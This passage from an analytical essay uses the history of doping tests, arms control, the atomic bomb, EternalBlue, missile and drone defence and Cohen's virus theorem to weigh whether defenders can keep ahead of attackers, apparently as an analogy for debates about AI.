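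For the question of detection, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Even at 21.2 per cent, about 93 of the 440 athletes who gave samples would have doped in the past year, if those athletes were typical. Testers caught two. At the bottom of the margin of error the number would be about 43. (Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because tests detect mainly recent use and an athlete can stop before a championship. Of course, stopping in time is one way of beating the test.)

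The chance of getting caught affects how many people keep a rule. Suppose a doper gains $g$ if nobody notices and loses $L$ if a test is positive, which happens with probability $q$. Doping pays on average unless

$$\frac{L}{g} > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $q = 2/93$, getting caught has to be about 46 times as bad as getting away with it is good. If an athlete faced ten such independent tests a year, the chance of at least one positive would rise to about 20 per cent and the ratio would fall to about 4. Repeated inspection can therefore achieve a lot even when each inspection is poor, but the real benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests because a method that beats one test will probably beat the next.

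The survey could not show how much the honest athletes lost, because nobody can match anonymous answers to medals. Its data are also from 2011, and Ulrich and colleagues say the results do not show how common doping is now.

### How quickly a rule-keeper must respond

Whether a party can safely keep a rule that its rival may break depends largely on time. Suppose the rival starts cheating in secret. The honest party takes a time $D$ to detect this, then $C$ to decide what to do, then $R$ to carry out a response that works. These steps follow one another, so the response takes effect $D + C + R$ after the cheating began. If the cheat needs a time $A$ to gain a decisive advantage, meaning one that a later response cannot undo, then restraint is safe only if

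$$D + C + R < A.$$

German rearmament gives rough figures for each term. Starting from the secret agreements of 1922, the inspectors' final report came out in 1927, so detection took about 5 years. Britain and France began large rearmament programmes only in 1936, so the decision took about 9 more. Those programmes needed about another 4 years to produce the fighters, radar stations and tanks that the Allies had in 1940. Germany gained what looked like a decisive advantage in September 1938, when Britain and France gave up Czechoslovakia's border defences without a fight. That was 16 years after 1922, and

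$$5 + 9 + 4 = 18 > 16.$$

The Allies were about two years late because they took nine years to decide, not because of detection, which people usually think of as the hard part of arms control. If they had decided in one year, the total would have been 10 years and they would have had six to spare.

All of these dates involve judgement. Counting from 1919 instead of 1922 adds three years to both sides, so the result is the same. Choosing the attack of May 1940 as the decisive moment makes $A$ about 18 years, which turns a failure into a tie. Germany's advantage in 1938 was partly a bluff, but it had the same effect as a real advantage because its opponents gave way.

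The response time also depends on when a government starts. Allied troops were stationed in western Germany until 1930, and France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region, in January 1923 because Germany fell behind on reparations. In 1927 a credible threat to do this again would have taken weeks to arrange. By 1938 stopping Germany meant a major war. Waiting therefore used up the Allies' time and also made $R$ longer.

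In the Soviet case, detection took nearly 18 years, from the end of 1971 to October 1989. The decision to confront the Soviet government took about five months, and the response was never finished. The United States could tolerate a treaty that left this much time for cheating only because $A$ was so long. Its nuclear arsenal and the defensive research that Nixon had kept allowed it to live with a hidden Soviet programme for two decades. The Moriori, at the other extreme, detected the danger and debated it promptly, but their law ruled out any forceful response, so $R$ was in effect infinite.

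A party that wants to keep its word safely can therefore inspect more, agree in advance how it will respond, or stay strong enough that cheating would not bring a quick advantage. Alexander's worry about AI is mainly about $A$. If AI improved as suddenly as he feared, that party would have to detect cheating, decide what to do and respond, all within a few weeks or months.

### Agreements that governments mostly kept

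Governments have largely kept many arms agreements, although the cases of cheating are memorable. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and did. Some countries broke the ban on gas warfare, as Italy did in Ethiopia, but the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, though Syria had hidden some of its weapons and used them. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have also held better than many people expected.

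The condition helps explain some of these successes. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere within hours or days, and one secret test would not have changed the balance between countries that already had thousands of warheads. So $D$ was very short and $A$ very long. With gas, each side's soldiers would have noticed an attack at once and could have retaliated with gas of their own, whereas Ethiopia had no means of doing so.

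Inspection visibly helped the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles under it while each side's inspectors watched, and some inspectors were stationed outside the other side's factories. The inspections ended in 2001. The American government later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

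Nobody seems to have counted how many arms agreements governments have kept, and the count would be hard to interpret because a breach that stays secret looks like compliance. Before October 1989, a careful scholar might have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty with one suspected violation. Governments also prefer to sign agreements that require little of them, so some treaties succeed because they ban things governments had little interest in doing.

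Counting members also gives every country the same weight. The Biological Weapons Convention now has more than 180 members, and if ten of them were cheating, about 95 per cent would still be complying. The Soviet Union counted as only one member, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts.

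## When the defender's own inventions reached the attacker

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years and six weeks after the United States did, and it was a close copy of an American one. So even if the "bad guys" always trail behind, as LeCun expected, they can still get the weapon. The defender's safety depends on how long the lead lasts and what the defender does with it.

### A race against Germany

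Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. Their memorandum led the British government to investigate building one, and the British findings then influenced the Americans.

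American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew what he knew.

In fact the German project was small. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put its budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. The physicist Werner Heisenberg devoted half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear explosive, and no German scientist wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp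 and colleagues disagree sharply, but both sides accept that Germany never made an all-out effort. The head of the American team that investigated the project recalled that captured German scientists first reacted to the news of Hiroshima with "utter incredulity" (*The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall*, Physics Today).

The Allies could have known much of this earlier. Peierls read the German physics journals during the war and was reassured to find no sign of a crash programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, did not want to rely on negative evidence. By November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies had found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Los Alamos laboratory, but everyone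 else stayed. Japan, which had no serious bomb programme, became the target.

### The inventors lose control

In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory proposed that the government demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They thought that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement an arms race would start the next morning.

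James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945, where an aide told him, falsely, that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was out of town. Stimson may never have seen it, according to *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Four senior physicists who advised the government disagreed with the report. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political problems the bomb would create. On 21 June Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, agreed with them that the bomb should be used on Japan. Leo Szilard then organised a petition that gathered 136 signatures at Chicago and Oak Ridge, but it reached neither Stimson nor President Truman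 before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Historians still argue about whether a demonstration would have made Japan surrender. Either way, the scientists had built the bomb to protect people from Hitler, and they had almost no say in how it was used once it existed. Advocates of defensive AI usually assume that the well-meaning people who build a system will also decide what it is used for.

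### How the Soviet Union caught up

No German or Japanese spy got inside the Manhattan Project, but its secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which was then an ally and less of a worry. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes three Soviet sources at Los Alamos: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and David Greenglass, an army machinist. None knew about the other two. Most of the project's spies volunteered because they believed in communism, so there was no payment to trace.

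Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviet designers copied it because that was the quickest way to get one. The Department of Energy estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in a November 1950 news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, that Fuchs had sped up the work by one to two years. If he was right, perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb only until some time between late 1950 and late 1951, because Soviet physicists were good enough to build one without help. Two of them had calculated in 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

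Using the bomb probably shortened the American lead too. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb programme, explains that the programme was still mostly laboratory work in May 1945, when its leaders asked for another 400 people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it the state's highest priority. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Franck and colleagues had foreseen this, and wrote that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay it by leaving other countries to guess whether a bomb would work.

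The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American forecasters had expected to wait longer:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

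The first row is derived from the Franck committee's estimate that other countries would need three or four years after the bomb first appeared to overcome the American head start. Most of the other forecasts come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Groves gave inconsistent forecasts, including one of seven to ten years in September 1945. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb.

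Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the Soviet bomb, and were further from the truth. Groves knew how hard the engineering had been and that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He was right that industry and uranium would be the Soviet Union's main difficulties. But he did not expect Stalin to force a ruined country to put the bomb before almost everything else, and he seems to have ignored the spying, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster. Many people also kept saying "five years" from 1945 to 1949, without shortening the estimate as time passed.

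The CIA's director later argued that the agency's prediction had been wrong by only a few months, which is true of the earliest date it gave. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, uses the predicted date of 1953 and concludes that the Soviet Union built a bomb in half the predicted time.

The United States lost its lead, but the Soviet Union never used its bomb in war. The bomb may still have made Stalin bolder. In early 1950 he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, though historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced his decision.

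### Why the lead did not bring international control

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its officials said they wanted international control. Members of the Interim Committee generally favoured an agreement to make nuclear research public and set up inspections. They also wanted the United States to stay ahead in case relations got worse, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. Truman and Stimson hoped to trade technical information for Soviet concessions later.

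Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments arranged talks at the United Nations but said nothing to each other about what the bomb meant for them.

When the talks opened, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project and let in inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out inspections later, which would have disarmed the United States without giving it any way to check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and by the end of 1946 the talks had effectively failed.

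Both sides also had reasons to wait. Soviet scientists had originally promised Stalin a bomb in 1947, so he could expect to negotiate as an equal before long. American officials who believed Groves thought the Soviets wouldn't have a bomb until the 1960s. A government that overestimates its lead sees less need to bargain while the lead still has some value.

Threats did not work either. Stalin thought the Americans would use the bomb to put pressure on him, and he made a point of not giving way. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway once believed that an early American approach could have led to cooperation, but while writing his history he came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman said, although telling him openly about the American bomb might have left less bitterness.

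### The National Security Agency's tools, 2017

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign computers and also helps protect American ones. It found a security flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. American newspapers reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools.

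Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online for anyone to download. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got it.

On 12 May somebody used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the damage to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, partly by luck found a way to stop most of the spread on the first day. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied it.

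NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. It looked like another attempt to extort money, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several other governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

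Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to stealing American cruise missiles. The NSA had said in 2015 that it discloses 91 per cent of the flaws it finds, but that figure does not show how long it uses them first. A government that disclosed every flaw immediately would lose a valuable way of watching hostile states. Still, the NSA was years ahead of criminals and foreign governments, and hospitals got no benefit from that lead until the agency lost control of the tool.

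Keeping the tool secret might not have been enough, because using it could have revealed it to attackers. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that hackers linked to China were using versions of the agency's tools by March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec suspected that the hackers had copied them from an American attack.

### How long a lead has to last

A lead protects people only if it lasts longer than it takes to build a defence and install it. Let $L$ be the time between the moment defenders can start work and the moment an attacker can strike. If the defence takes $B$ to build and $I$ to install wherever it is needed, then the lead is long enough only if

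$$B + I < L.$$

Franck and colleagues made this argument about the atomic bomb in 1945. The only physical defence they could think of was to spread American industry and the population of the big cities so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level, and warned that this might be all the time the country had to disperse. The United States never attempted anything on that scale. It relied instead on deterring attacks by threatening retaliation, which cannot stop an attack once it is launched.

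In 2017 Microsoft had finished building the defence before the tool became public, so only installation remained:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tool | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

Users of supported versions of Windows therefore had 59 days to install a free patch. The English health service's computer agency sent hospitals alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April, but many still had not installed it by 12 May. Some had reason to delay, because an update can stop a scanner or a laboratory machine from working and should be tested first, by the same few technicians who keep everything else running. Some computers also ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft offered no free patch for them until after WannaCry struck.

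Suppose an organisation has 300 computers and patches half of the remaining ones every 20 days. After $t$ days the number still open to attack is

$$300 \times 2^{-t/20}.$$

That leaves about 39 computers unpatched on the day of WannaCry and 8 on the day of NotPetya. The number falls below one only after about 165 days, roughly the few months by which Brockman thinks open-weight models trail the best ones. A program that spreads by itself may need only one unpatched computer to get in. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to reach patched ones, so even patching every computer would not have stopped it everywhere.

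The example makes defenders look worse than they were. More than a billion computers ran Windows, and WannaCry infected far fewer than one in a thousand of them. Most people were safe because their computers had updated automatically in time or were not reachable from outside. The damage fell mainly on organisations that were slow to update, including some hospitals.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got the technology for a bomb from a civilian business. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German firm that enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed, can also enrich uranium for weapons. In 1974 the subcontractor sent Khan to help translate secret centrifuge designs from German into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs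 and the names of companies that sold the parts.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was selling centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through his own network. The network broke up after October 2003, when American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later claimed that the Dutch had been ready to arrest Khan in 1975 but let him go because the CIA wanted to watch him. If he was right, the authorities knew about the leak almost from the start.

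### What delay was worth

Secrecy and control of materials did not stop any of these inventions from spreading, but supporters can reply that these measures were only meant to delay the spread. By that standard, the measures did fairly well.

Uranium is the best example. Franck and colleagues were right that the United States could not corner the supply forever, because the metal is fairly common. But in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists then found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the head of the project thought the find had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Gordin concludes that American control of uranium slowed the Soviet project significantly. The date for the first bomb slipped from 1947 to 1949, partly because uranium was short and partly because a reactor had to close for a year.

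The United States did use some of the time to build up a stock of roughly 200 bombs, establish NATO in April 1949, and learn to detect distant nuclear tests. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the discovery of the Soviet test to a weather aircraft that flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion.

Export controls slowed Khan's customers too. Governments tightened them after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and centrifuges need special metals and precise parts that few companies make. Libya had paid for a complete enrichment plant, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Poor management and a shortage of trained engineers also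 slowed these countries, so nobody can say how much of the delay export controls caused. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, more than 80 years after the first test.

Even in 2017, a short delay helped. If the Shadow Brokers had published the tool before Microsoft knew about the flaw, every Windows computer the tool could reach would have been open to attack, with no patch available.

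Defenders can delay an attacker most easily when the weapon requires something scarce. Stealing the bomb's design saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors. Khan could copy drawings in a few weeks, but Pakistan then needed years to use them to enrich uranium. The NSA's tool was a file, so anyone who downloaded it had a working copy immediately, and WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak.

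## When attacking cost less than defending

A defender can stay ahead of its enemies for years and still be badly protected if each attack costs far more to stop than to launch. The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one attack divided by the cost of launching it, so using a $2 million missile to shoot down a $20,000 drone gives a ratio of 100. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources can afford a ratio of up to ten if it commits all of them.

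Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, turned this idea into a test in February 1985. Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Nitze said the shield had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that extra defence must cost less than the extra attack it offsets. Otherwise the Soviet Union could cancel each improvement by building more missiles, and would spend less than the United States doing so.

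Nitze's test excludes one-time costs, such as the price of a radar network. Suppose the radars cost $10 billion, each interceptor costs $5 million and each enemy missile costs $20 million. Stopping 100 missiles costs an average of $105 million each, more than five times the price of a missile. But stopping the 101st costs only $5 million, so the enemy gains nothing by building it.

A destroyer costs about $2 billion and carries some 300 people, so its captain should fire a $2 million missile at a $20,000 drone, even though the missile costs 100 times as much as the drone. The cost ratio matters when the attacker can keep sending drones.

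### Intercontinental missiles

The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of how well the country could stop North Korean missiles, finds that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack. The system that defends the continental United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a device that steers itself into an incoming warhead in space.

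These interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and the tests were easier than stopping a real attack would be. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference.

Firing several interceptors at each missile ought to help. If each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

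$$1 - 0.45^4 \approx 0.96.$$

The chance of stopping all ten missiles is then about 66 per cent. But the shots are unlikely to be independent. Four interceptors with the same design fault will fail together, and if the radars pick out the wrong object, all four may chase it.

The hardest part of missile defence is telling the warhead from decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so the balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release empty ones beside it. If the defence fires four interceptors at each object, its 44 interceptors can cover only 11 objects, so a single missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons would use them all. The existing interceptors cost about $70 million each, and the next model will cost more than $500 million each.

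Outsiders do not know how good North Korea's decoys are. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a few missiles that carry simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the first edition of the physicists' study.

Putting several warheads on one missile works the same way, except that every object is a real bomb. The United States began putting three warheads on its Minuteman III missiles in 1970, partly to get past Soviet defences. Two years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States left it in 2002. Russia has since announced several weapons designed to evade American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. Both countries had other reasons to arm, but the American Physical Society thinks American defences gave them an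 incentive.

A defender could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile in its first few minutes, while its engines are still burning. The interceptors would have to be close by, and one way to manage that is to keep them in orbit. But each satellite passes near North Korea only briefly, so most of them are out of reach at any given moment. The physicists estimate that stopping ten liquid-fuelled missiles launched together, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would take about 5,500 interceptors and cost $100 billion to $180 billion. An eleventh missile would require about 550 more interceptors, at $10 billion to $18 billion. The missile itself would cost about $20 million, which makes the ratio

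$$\frac{10{,}000\text{ to }18{,}000\text{ million}}{20\text{ million}} = 500\text{ to }900.$$

The study rounds this to 1,000. North Korea's newer solid-fuelled missiles burn out sooner, and stopping ten of those would take about 36,000 interceptors.

These estimates use launch prices from 2012, and launches have become much cheaper since, but launching accounts for only about 40 per cent of the total cost, so even free launches would leave the ratio above 300. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States might just be able to afford such a race against North Korea alone, but it could not afford one against Russia or China.

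### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks from any country, a plan now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of that would go on buying the system, and interceptors in space would make up about 70 per cent of the purchase cost. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the CBO assumed that stopping ten missiles at once could take about 7,800 of these interceptors, which air resistance would bring down within about five years. On these figures, the space interceptors cost about $70 billion for each missile they could stop at one time, or 3,500 times the price of the missile.

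The CBO says even this system "would not be an impenetrable shield" against Russia or China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that the CBO had not priced what he was building, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. He expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035. His objection is reasonable because the CBO had to guess at the design, but much of the difference between the two estimates may come from building less. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that Guetlein told Congress the final design might leave out the space interceptors.

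The plan has already become more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage will mostly connect and upgrade existing systems, to deter a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term, which is close to what Nitze said 41 years earlier. Funding for even the reduced plan is uncertain. *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the general said in August there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority.

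Israel's Iron Dome, which inspired Golden Dome's name, reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* argues that this is no evidence that Golden Dome would work. Iron Dome also has a poor cost-exchange ratio, since its interceptors cost around $50,000 and many of the rockets cost less than $1,000. Israel can tolerate this because it ignores rockets that will land in empty fields, and because a rocket that gets through does limited damage, whereas a single nuclear warhead could kill a million people.

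### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents in Afghanistan made bombs from fertiliser, a battery and a simple switch. The Pentagon organisation responsible for countering them estimated that a typical one cost about $265 in 2009. Congress gave that organisation more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. The Pentagon also spent over $40 billion on about 27,000 heavily armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast. Insurgents planted well over 100,000 bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the United States spent roughly half a million dollars per bomb, nearly 2,000 times the $265 estimate.

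The effort did save lives. Jammers stopped insurgents from setting off bombs by radio, and by 2007 insurgents in Iraq had to plant several times as many bombs for each casualty as in 2004. American deaths in Iraq from all causes fell from 904 in 2007 to 314 in 2008. The trucks were not the only reason for the drop. They arrived at about the same time as some 30,000 extra troops, and many Sunni tribes had changed sides. Insurgents adapted to the jammers by using wires and pressure plates. In Afghanistan, roadside bombs killed roughly 150 foreign troops in 2008, 370 in 2010 and 130 in 2012, when Afghan forces were taking over much of the fighting.

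The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared American army units before and after they received better vehicles. Replacing unarmoured vehicles with moderately armoured ones clearly reduced deaths in infantry units. The new trucks cost about three times as much as the moderately armoured ones, but Rohlfs and Sullivan found that they did not reduce deaths further. If they are right, a large part of the $40 billion bought protection that soldiers could have had for much less.

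The United States had invaded Iraq, so it was hardly the good-faith defender there, and its experience is useful here only as evidence about costs. It could afford the spending, and lack of money was not why it left either war. Cheap bombs let a weak opponent keep inflicting casualties until American voters and leaders no longer wanted to fight, which fits Arreguín-Toft's account of how weaker sides win.

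### Drones and interceptors

Between late 2023 and January 2025, American warships fired about 200 Standard missiles at drones and missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched at ships in the Red Sea. Each Standard missile cost $2 million to $4 million. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship, so in that sense the defence worked well. But the Navy had come to protect trade, which it did not restore. Merchant ships stayed away, and the International Monetary Fund found that trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024.

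Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with its own version of Iran's Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that flies to a target and explodes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimates that each drone costs about $35,000. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, but the bigger problem is supply. In 2025, Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones, including decoys, while the manufacturer delivered about 600 of these interceptors to all its customers. Even if Ukraine had received all of them, it could have shot down only about 1% of the drones.

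Ukraine has therefore turned to cheaper defences, including machine guns on trucks, jamming and small drones that ram other drones. The cost of a kill is the price of the interceptor divided by its chance of hitting. A $3,000 interceptor that hits one time in three costs $9,000 per kill.

| Attacking weapon | Defending weapon | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Houthi drone, about $20,000 | Standard missile, $2.1 million | 105 |
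| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot interceptor, $4 million | 114 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Laser-guided rocket, about $30,000 | 0.9 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, $3,000, hitting one time in three | 0.26 |

The first three rows assume that every shot hits, which favors the defender. None includes the cost of the crews, radars and aircraft that a defender also needs. Still, replacing the interceptor can improve the ratio by a factor of several hundred, and Ukraine did this within a few years. A bad ratio may therefore mean only that a defender has not yet built the right weapon.

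Cheap interceptors are too slow to catch a ballistic missile. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) judges that Ukraine is defending itself effectively, except against Russia's ballistic missile attacks on cities. He reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones of all kinds a day. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to build 300,000 drones by 2027, about as many as Ukraine makes in two to four weeks.

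About three months later the United States went to war with Iran. Ferguson argues that the United States lost a war it should have won because it relied on small numbers of very expensive weapons and had no large drone or anti-drone forces. He thinks "drone walls", each made of thousands of coordinated drones, could have protected American bases and Gulf oil facilities, and might have kept the Strait of Hormuz open. Nobody can test this claim, and his essay argues for rearmament. In one place he calls the result a stalemate, so "lost" may be too strong.

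In Ferguson's account, the United States attacked Iran, so Iran was the defender, and cheap drones helped it hold out. They also help Ukraine. A low price helps whichever side has less money, often the defender. Ferguson expects this to change as countries with large factories and data centres learn to build and coordinate drones in huge numbers.

### Many entry points

A defender usually has many places to guard, and an attacker may need only one of them. Suppose an organisation has 100 entry points, such as computers, staff accounts and suppliers, and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding for a year. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

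$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

An organisation that protects each entry point almost perfectly will therefore still have a break-in about two years out of three. With 500 entry points, the chance that all of them hold is less than 1 per cent.

Real entry points are not independent, because many run the same software or depend on the same technician. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that opens all 100 at once, and each point also has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing by itself. Each still holds about 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that all of them hold is now

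$$0.995 \times 0.995^{100} \approx 0.60.$$

When systems share flaws, break-ins become less frequent because more of the failures happen together, but an attacker who finds a shared flaw gets into every system. WannaCry and NotPetya did so much damage partly because so many organisations ran the same flawed version of Windows.

Defenders can also make sure that one failure isn't enough. Suppose that an intruder who gets past an entry point then has to get past an alarm and a locked database, each of which stops nine intruders in ten. An entry point now lets an attacker reach the data with a probability of $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$, and the chance of a year without a theft rises to

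$$0.9999^{100} \approx 0.99.$$

Two mediocre layers have raised the chance of a safe year from 37 to 99 per cent, assuming that they fail independently. If one stolen administrator password both switches off the alarm and opens the database, the two layers act as only one, and the chance of a safe year is about 90 per cent.

The calculation also ignores the attacker's effort, although finding the one weak point among a hundred takes skill and time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many poorly defended companies have escaped harm because there are too few skilled criminals to attack them all. These companies would lose that protection if AI made attacks easy.

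### Cohen's proof about viruses

In 1984 Fred Cohen described programs that spread by copying themselves into other programs, and called them viruses. He also proved that no program can identify every virus without making a mistake.

His proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists, one that correctly classifies any program as a virus or not a virus. Somebody then writes a program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the program's own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector classifies it as not a virus, the program infects other programs, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

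Criminals do something similar by hand. They buy antivirus products, test a new virus against them and change it until none of the products detects it. A defender can make this harder by keeping part of the detector on its own servers, where criminals cannot experiment with it freely.

The proof rules out perfect detectors but allows very good ones. Suppose a company has a million files, 100 of them infected, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of infected files and wrongly flags one clean file in 10,000. It will find 99 of the infected files and raise about 100 false alarms. A technician can check 199 files in a few days but could never check a million. A defender willing to accept more false alarms can also avoid the problem altogether by letting its computers run only programs on an approved list. This blocks viruses that nobody has seen before, but it also blocks a lot of harmless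 software.

Cohen's theorem gives attackers less of an advantage than people sometimes suppose. It guarantees that any detector will be wrong about some program, but the mistake may be a false alarm rather than a missed virus. If a detector does miss some viruses, the theorem does not establish how much work an attacker must do to find one of them.

### When both sides spend more

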